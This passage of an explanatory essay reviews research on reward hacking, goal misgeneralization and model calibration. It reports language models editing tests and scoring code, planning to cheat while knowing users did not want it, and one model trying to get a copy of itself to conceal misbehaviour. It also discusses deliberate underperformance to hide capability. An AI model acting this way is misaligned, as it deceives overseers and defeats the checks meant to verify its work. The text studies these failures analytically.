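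Pan and colleagues also raised capability without enlarging the network. With one Riverraid proxy, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not. Giving cars finer control over their acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the COVID simulation. In these last two cases the proxy reward hardly changed, so they are weaker evidence that pursuing the proxy more successfully caused the loss.

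The main experiment isolates capability well because it changes the size of the network while keeping the proxy the same. But each network learned from scratch, so the results show what larger networks learn to do with a flawed reward, not what an existing agent would do if someone gave it a faster computer.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Researchers can give a system more search without retraining it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this with language models and reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They called this the gold model and used its judgements to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million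 and 3 billion parameters.

In their simplest method, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means a wider search for the same flawed goal. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moved the answers from the model's usual behaviour by their KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that number, the average gold score R follows this curve:

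R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further search pulls it back down. Both depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance (d) | Number of answers (n) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
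| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | about 5 × 10^21 | 2.1 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10^43 | 0 |

At d = 10, searching gives a result no better than the model's first answer, and beyond that point the result is worse. These values of α and β are only an illustration, and no one could generate enough answers to reach the peak they imply. The largest n in the experiments was 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. With a weak proxy, the gold score could peak and begin to fall within that range.

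Gao and colleagues chose the formula based on results for n up to 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to 60,000. The prediction held, which makes it less likely that they had simply found a curve to fit their data.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, so the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, whose gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores for a single question are noisy, but most people would surely prefer the sponge. The gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't measure the gap between its scores and what people want.

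They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers from the start and gained less from the search. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores, which widened with more search, was almost the same size. This is evidence against the simple rule that larger models exploit a flawed goal more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

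Improving the goal by using a larger proxy, or one trained on more comparisons, raised the gold scores. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), looked at methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. It found a similar rise and fall, which followed the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning. The smaller, less capable models made a cruder mistake, relying more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer.

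### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn a flawed goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

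Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

To check what the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, just before it passed through. The agent's behaviour therefore matched neither its designers' goal nor the critic's estimates. "Go right" describes what the agent did, but the result suggests that a trained network may not keep a single goal in one place.

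The same thing happened in a game where the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Collecting keys had started as a means of opening chests and had become something close to a goal in itself.

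Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck in an unfamiliar level. An incapable agent can cause only accidents, whereas a capable one can use its skills to reach much worse outcomes. Their CoinRun experiment shows that skill can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal doesn't. But they didn't vary the agent's capability, so the experiment doesn't show that a more capable agent would be more likely to learn the wrong goal.

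The fault was also easy to reduce. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to seek the coin after training with the coin only at the end of each level. That agent could keep learning in the new levels, but received no rewards there.

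These remedies worked partly because the researchers knew which coincidence to break. Even then, a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues had an agent look for cheese in a maze, and placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

### Models that cheat and know that nobody wanted it

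A CoinRun agent has no concept of a designer, so it can't know that it has the wrong goal. But current language models can describe in detail what their users want. Testing whether this knowledge prevents reward hacking therefore bears on the dispute over whether an agent that understands a wish will also care about it.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a range of programming and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes changed the scoring code or found the reference answer instead of doing the work. METR detected this in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire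 scoring function, which made the function easier to get round and may have drawn o3's attention to the possibility. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it may have misunderstood those tasks. But misunderstanding can't easily explain the plans that o3 itself said went against the user's intention.

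METR also tested four instructions on one of the tasks, such as to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat, running o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

This is good evidence that a model can identify what people want and do something else. It is less clear why o3 did so. METR thought models might treat some tests as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge, and it admitted that its story about scientists was contrived enough for o3 to see through. A model's later answer may also differ from what guided its choice. However, METR checked a sample of o3's private reasoning with OpenAI's help, and in the cases its classifier had flagged, the reasoning was very similar to the explanation in o3's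 output.

People who did the same tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR had occasionally seen.

METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but it hadn't measured the rates across models. Even measured rates wouldn't show whether greater capability caused an increase. The tests didn't reward o3 for its score, so its cheating presumably reflected something it had learned in training. A newer model usually has both more skill and a different training history, and either could explain more cheating.

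METR considered most of the cheating fairly harmless, because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR was more worried that rewarding such behaviour in training might teach a model to scheme, or favour misaligned models over those that try to do what their developers want. The tests of o3 don't show whether this happens.

### Tasks that are impossible to do honestly

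A clever solution is often hard to tell from a cheat. To avoid this problem, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automatic tests for programming problems so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test required the program to report that 7 is not prime. The models were told to follow the instructions if the two disagreed, so a program could pass only by breaking the rules.

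When Zhong and colleagues changed one expected test result per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks based on bugs in real software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent of the shorter, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote programs that treated the tests as special cases.

More capable models generally cheated more on the software tasks. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated less than its older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, so something other than capability can lower the cheating rate even as capability rises. Better training is the obvious candidate, though the experiment can't confirm it.

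Zhong and colleagues isolated the effect of instructions much better than the effect of capability, because they could change the wording and keep the same model. In a version with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92 per cent of the short problems. A strict prompt that told it to stop and report any faulty test lowered this to 1 per cent. The loosest prompt asked for a program that met the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the cheating recorded with that prompt may have been an attempt to resolve conflicting instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time with another prompt that left out the request to pass the tests.

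Stricter wording had less effect elsewhere. With it, o3 still cheated on 33 per cent of the short problems, and GPT-5's cheating rate on the software tasks fell only from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person to look at worked better for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate on the software tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

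A cleaning robot with a button for reporting impossible requests might likewise leave its sensor alone. The large differences between prompts suggest that these models weigh a passing score against other things, and that a few sentences are sometimes enough to change what they do.

Reward hacking also occurs outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models in eight settings, some of which involved no code, and found that every leading model it examined exploited flaws in the instructions or scoring. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rates.

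### When cheating hides how capable a model is

To find out whether capable models cheat more, researchers need a measure of capability that cheating doesn't affect, and this has become harder to get. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

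METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It calculated what would happen if it discarded those attempts or counted them as successes instead:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

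Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos if METR counts cheating as failure. If METR counts cheating as success, its estimate for the model is more than 20 times as high and far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

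Each of these choices can bias the measurement. Counting cheating as a failure can understate a model's skill, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with the ability to write the software when it has only shown that it can find a flaw in the test. Finding such flaws is a real capability, and a worrying one in an agent with a crude goal, but METR didn't set out to measure it. Any graph that plots cheating against scores on ordinary benchmarks has the same problem, because undetected cheating can raise those scores too.

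METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. It found the open cheating reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that hardly cheated, because that model might have learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

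### Systematic and incoherent failure

Most of these experiments look for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. But AI models also fail inconsistently, making different mistakes on different attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models take on harder tasks. Their results are the main experimental evidence against the picture of a capable agent with a steady but crude goal.

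They divided a model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose a family asks its robot four times to set the heating to 20°C:

| Robot's settings (°C) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
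|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 21, 25, 21, 25 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

If the right target is 20, a robot that always chooses 23 behaves as if it had the wrong target. A robot that alternates between 17 and 23 is also off by 3 each time, but the only target its choices consistently fit is their average, which is the right one. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

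They measured it by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3.

On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but Hägele and colleagues also found it when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. They didn't establish why. Small random errors may build up over a long attempt, or a model that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish.

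Model size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

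A larger model can have a higher error-incoherence than a small one and still make less random error. If a small model has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4, variance accounts for 40 per cent of its error. If a larger model has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 2, variance accounts for 67 per cent of its error, even though its variance is half the small model's and its total error is 3 instead of 10.

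Bias also doesn't always come from a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may have learned something false about chemistry. Hägele and colleagues believed that none of their tasks had seriously misspecified rewards, which makes their study different from those of Pan and Gao. They expect that where a reward is badly specified, the resulting bias would account for most of the remaining error as models improved, because training would remove the other errors. o3's behaviour on the RE-Bench task that it hacked in every run fits this expectation. Their study is therefore good evidence that capable models won't develop a steady wrong goal whenever a task gets hard, but weak evidence about what they do when developers reward the wrong thing.

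Random failure is still dangerous. A fault that occurs once in every 1,000 runs has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 runs, and a single faulty run may be enough to delete a hospital's records. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents. People can often guard against them by repeating the work. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Similarly, averaging the heating robot's settings of 17 and 23 gives the right temperature, 20, but averaging doesn't help if the robot always chooses 23. This remedy is less useful once an agent acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

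Steady pursuit of a wrong goal is harder to guard against than random errors because its mistakes push in the same direction. Copies of the agent may make the same mistake, so checking one against another may not help. An agent that keeps the same goal across steps can also take precautions against people who try to stop it. Random errors might jam the front door, but they are unlikely to jam it, disable the phone and send the technician away in the right order.

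However, Hägele and colleagues measured consistency between runs, not within a single run. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 99 runs out of 100 but skilfully pursues a bad goal from beginning to end in the other. Most of its error would count as variance, because the bad run differs so much from the rest. But during that run, people would be dealing with an agent that had a steady goal and all of its usual capabilities.

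## Tests of whether AI models know what they cannot do

An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail can stop, ask for help or leave the job to someone else. Loosemore expected any very capable machine to know its own weaknesses, and researchers can partly test this on current AI models. They ask a model how sure it is of an answer, let it say that it doesn't know, or have it predict whether it will complete a task. Then they compare its replies with its actual results.

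### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a well-calibrated model is 70 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be right. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives its confidence in each answer as either 90 or 50 per cent:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
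| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 points |

The average gap is 20 percentage points. Many researchers instead square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Here that gives √((30² + 10²)/2), or about 22 points. A real test needs far more than ten questions, because one lucky guess in a group of five raises that group's accuracy by 20 points.

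A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If this model had stated 50 per cent confidence in each of its ten answers, its calibration error would have been zero, because it got five right. But its stated confidence would not have helped anyone decide which answers to check.

Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random confidence scores 0.5 on average and perfect discrimination scores 1. The example has five right answers and five wrong ones, which make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so discrimination is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.6.

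In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates were better when the model first saw several of its own attempts. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

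Other researchers found more limited self-knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models and found that they had some ability to recognise what they didn't know, but much less than people. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and concluded that large enough models had some grasp of how much they knew about it.

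A model's reports about its own knowledge can also depend on how the question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made its replies more consistent.

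### Confidence on very hard questions

Models did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked eight models to answer each question and rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The models got between 2.7 and 13.4 per cent of the questions right, and their calibration errors ranged from 73 to 89 points. OpenAI's o1 was right 8 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 93 per cent.

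The organisers' method of choosing questions exaggerates this overconfidence. Contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and the organisers rejected those that the models could answer. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90 per cent confident in each of 1,000 answers will get about 100 of them wrong. If an examiner keeps only the questions it got wrong, the model will score zero on them despite being 90 per cent confident in each answer.

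Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case a model loses marks for being confident and correct. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions could have wrong answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam, reports that flawed questions bias accuracy and calibration scores.

Newer models have lower calibration errors, partly because they get more questions right. If a model always claims to be certain, its calibration error is the percentage of questions it gets wrong. The last column of this table gives each model's percentage of wrong answers for comparison. The results for the newest four models come from an encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

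| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is far below GPT-4o's, but only 4 points lower than it would have been if the model had given 100 per cent confidence for every answer. Accuracy has kept rising, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 55.5 per cent. At that accuracy, a model that always gave 95 per cent confidence would have an error of about 40 points, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

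o3 looks like the exception, because its error was so much lower than that of models with similar accuracy. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, investigated by replacing its stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100. The random numbers gave an error of 36 points, against 34 for o3's own figures, which was not a significant difference. o3 had spread its confidence more evenly than earlier models, but its more confident answers were not noticeably more accurate.

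On easy mathematics problems, o3 was underconfident. It got 96.7 per cent right, but its average confidence was 84 per cent and its calibration error was 24 points. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9 points, although it didn't give an explanation. This suggests that a single way of asking may not reveal everything a model can report about its reliability. The models' confidence also varied somewhat with difficulty. For example, o4-mini's average confidence was 99 per cent on the easy problems and 77 per cent on the exam.

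### Why a model might guess

A model may guess because it can't recognise its ignorance, or because its training rewarded guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the second explanation accounts for many of the false statements that AI models make with confidence (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). They looked at ten well-known tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

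Suppose a model can answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the model scores 60 by answering "I don't know" to the rest and about 70 by guessing. Developers who choose between models by their scores will prefer the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

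p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model scores best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise saying "I don't know". The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90 per cent. With a 1-point penalty, the 40 guesses in the example would gain about 10 points and lose 30. The model that guessed would finish with 40 points, compared with 60 for the one that said "I don't know".

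Models also learn to make errors earlier in training, when they learn to predict text. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. They add that models are often well calibrated at this point but may become less so with further training, such as reinforcement learning.

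People's preferences may contribute to this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a model can earn more reward by sounding sure than by being accurate, which is a form of reward hacking.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how well a model could recognise its ignorance if it were rewarded for admitting it. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It faced no penalty for being wrong, so its training may have outweighed the instruction, or it may have been unable to tell that it didn't know.

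Saying "I don't know" at the right moment doesn't require much intelligence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never make things up if it answered questions from a fixed list, did arithmetic with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The cleaning robot with the broom could be equally reliable if it stopped whenever it met something not on its list. A more capable agent has a harder job, because it can attempt many tasks that it may not be able to do.

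### Predicting success before starting

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models made better predictions than less capable ones, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

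Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the models would use their predictions to choose work. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. The model could decline a contract at no cost, or accept it and gain $1 if it succeeded or lose $1 if it failed. They chose the contracts so that the model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each one. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly what it could do would earn about $4.50. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could see the full record throughout.

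The models mostly chose sensibly given what they believed. If a model thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of success, it expects on average to gain 80 cents from successes and lose 20 cents from failures, so accepting looks worthwhile. But if the true chance is 50 per cent, it will make nothing on average. Teaching the model to make better decisions would not fix this, because the fault is in its estimate of its own ability.

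Experience helped some models more than others. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which contracts it could do. All the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, even after failing at about half of the contracts they had tried.

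Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' private reasoning in these two experiments so that a model couldn't solve the problem before making its prediction. The models might have predicted better if they had been able to think first. A model's stated confidence may also differ from what guides its choices, but here it strongly predicted which contracts the model accepted. This makes it less likely that the models were merely saying something that sounded confident.

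### Judging progress and finished work

Barkan and colleagues gave models 499 longer software tasks and asked them to predict their chances of success again after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned privately before acting judged their chances no better than the others.

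Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test on 100 harder software tasks with newer models. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance that the work would succeed. The second copy made its estimate before the work began, during it or after it. Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the copy that reviewed finished work to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The last three columns show how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points:

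| Model | Actual success | Before starting | Reviewing the result | Looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 39 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 55 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 34 | 20 |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted an average success rate of 99 per cent before starting, but it succeeded on only 22 of the 100 tasks. Seeing the finished work didn't clearly help any of the models tell success from failure. Discrimination fell slightly after the work, from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, but with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

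The models expressed more doubt as the work progressed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at the three-quarter point, which was below its actual success rate. But its confidence fell on the tasks it went on to complete as well as on those it failed, so stopping the agent whenever it became doubtful would also have ended attempts that were going to succeed.

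Looking for bugs helped most when it found something an ordinary review had missed. In one task, the agent had to make a library website return an extra piece of information about each book. It made a one-line change, which failed. An ordinary reviewer had judged the change sensible and given it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave out the new information, and lowered its estimate to 25 per cent.

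This is much like unawareness caused by inattention, which a well-placed remark can correct. But the instruction didn't improve every model's judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so it became less overconfident but no better at spotting failures. Anyone who knew its record could have achieved the same result by subtracting a fixed amount from its estimates.

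Comparing predictions from several models is not a reliable check either. Before the work began, the three models' predictions of whether an agent would succeed matched in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those matching predictions were right.

A model that reports success on a failed program is lying only if it knows the program fails. Otherwise it is mistaken. Deception isn't needed to explain Kaddour and colleagues' results, because the reviewer was often wrong about work that another copy of the model had done. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own work more highly than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's work more highly than its own, so favouritism can't explain the general overconfidence.

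### Whether self-knowledge improves with capability

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic overestimated themselves most. People in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing a task well takes much the same skills as judging whether it was done well. If this is also true of AI models, more capable models should also assess their own performance more accurately.

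Critics, including Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, replied that much of the pattern could be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone places themselves at the 62nd percentile, whatever their skill. People in the bottom quarter average about the 12th percentile, so they overestimate themselves by 50 points. People in the top quarter average about the 88th, so they underestimate themselves by 26. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's even though skilled people had no more insight into their ability than anyone else. Bad luck on the test also gives some people scores below their real ability, which makes their self-estimates look more inflated than they are.

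Because of the artefact, comparing average estimates with average scores can't establish that unskilled people are worse at judging themselves, though this doesn't show that they judge themselves accurately. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam have the same problem, since a model's calibration error can fall just because it gets more questions right. Discrimination is a better measure here because raising or lowering every estimate by the same amount doesn't affect it.

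By that measure, self-knowledge doesn't consistently improve with capability. On short programming problems, it improved across the Claude models but showed no trend across the GPT and Llama models. On longer tasks, the models that solved more problems were usually no better at predicting which ones they would solve. This is some evidence that a very capable agent wouldn't necessarily know its weaknesses. The results don't rule out improvement through training, since hardly any of these models were trained specifically to predict their own success.

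People are not a very high standard of comparison either. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models predicted which questions they would get right about as well as people did, or better. They had no comparable data on people doing long programming tasks, which would be much more expensive to collect.

### Accurate forecasts in the service of a bad goal

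All these tests need a way to mark the result, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, and a model does well if it predicts its marks accurately. The tests can reveal mistakes of fact and reasoning. They can also show whether a model allows for problems it hasn't thought of, because those problems lower its success rate. But they can't show whether the goal itself is wrong, because the marks only measure how well the model achieves it.

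Suppose the cleaning robot estimates that tape has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the dust reading at zero all day. If the tape works on nine days out of ten, the robot is perfectly calibrated. Its forecasts help it choose between tape and sealant, but they don't help it see that the family wanted a clean floor.

Researchers could instead ask the robot to predict whether the family would approve. It might be well calibrated about that too and still use the tape. In METR's tests, o3 similarly planned to cheat, even though it could recognise, when asked, that the user didn't want it to.

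Better self-knowledge could make an agent with a bad goal more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that knew which steps would fail would be harder to catch. An agent that hides its ability by deliberately doing badly on a test would also be harder to catch if it knew what it could do. Suppose it can answer 70 questions out of 100 but believes it can answer 90. If it aims for a score of 60 by deliberately getting 30 of those 90 wrong, it will score only about 47, and the unexpectedly low result may give it away.

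## Evidence from animals and humans with simple innate drives

People are the only known case of a powerful general learner that starts life with fairly simple drives. A newborn likes sweet tastes, dislikes pain and looks at faces, and thirty years later may perform surgery or command an army. Optimists about AI point out that most people turn out decent. Pessimists reply that people have drives nobody knows how to build into an AI, and that people have often treated those weaker than themselves terribly.

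### A large learner with a small source of reward

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the brain as a general learning system that starts out almost empty. On his account, the genome supplies the learning machinery, a source of reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and experience supplies the rest. Cannell thought this was partly because genomes have limited space. A genome can specify every connection in a brain of 1,000 neurons, but not in a human brain of about 100 billion neurons.

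His best evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed typical features of visual cortex and functioned as such, though not quite as well as the normal kind. Some blind people learn to navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

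Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain in a similar way in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised January 2026). His "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, takes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. Its outputs are random at first and improve with experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the primary drives and sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks people and squirrels acquire such different skills, even though they may learn in roughly similar ways, because their steering subsystems reward different things. To simplify, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, and a person's rewards gaining status.

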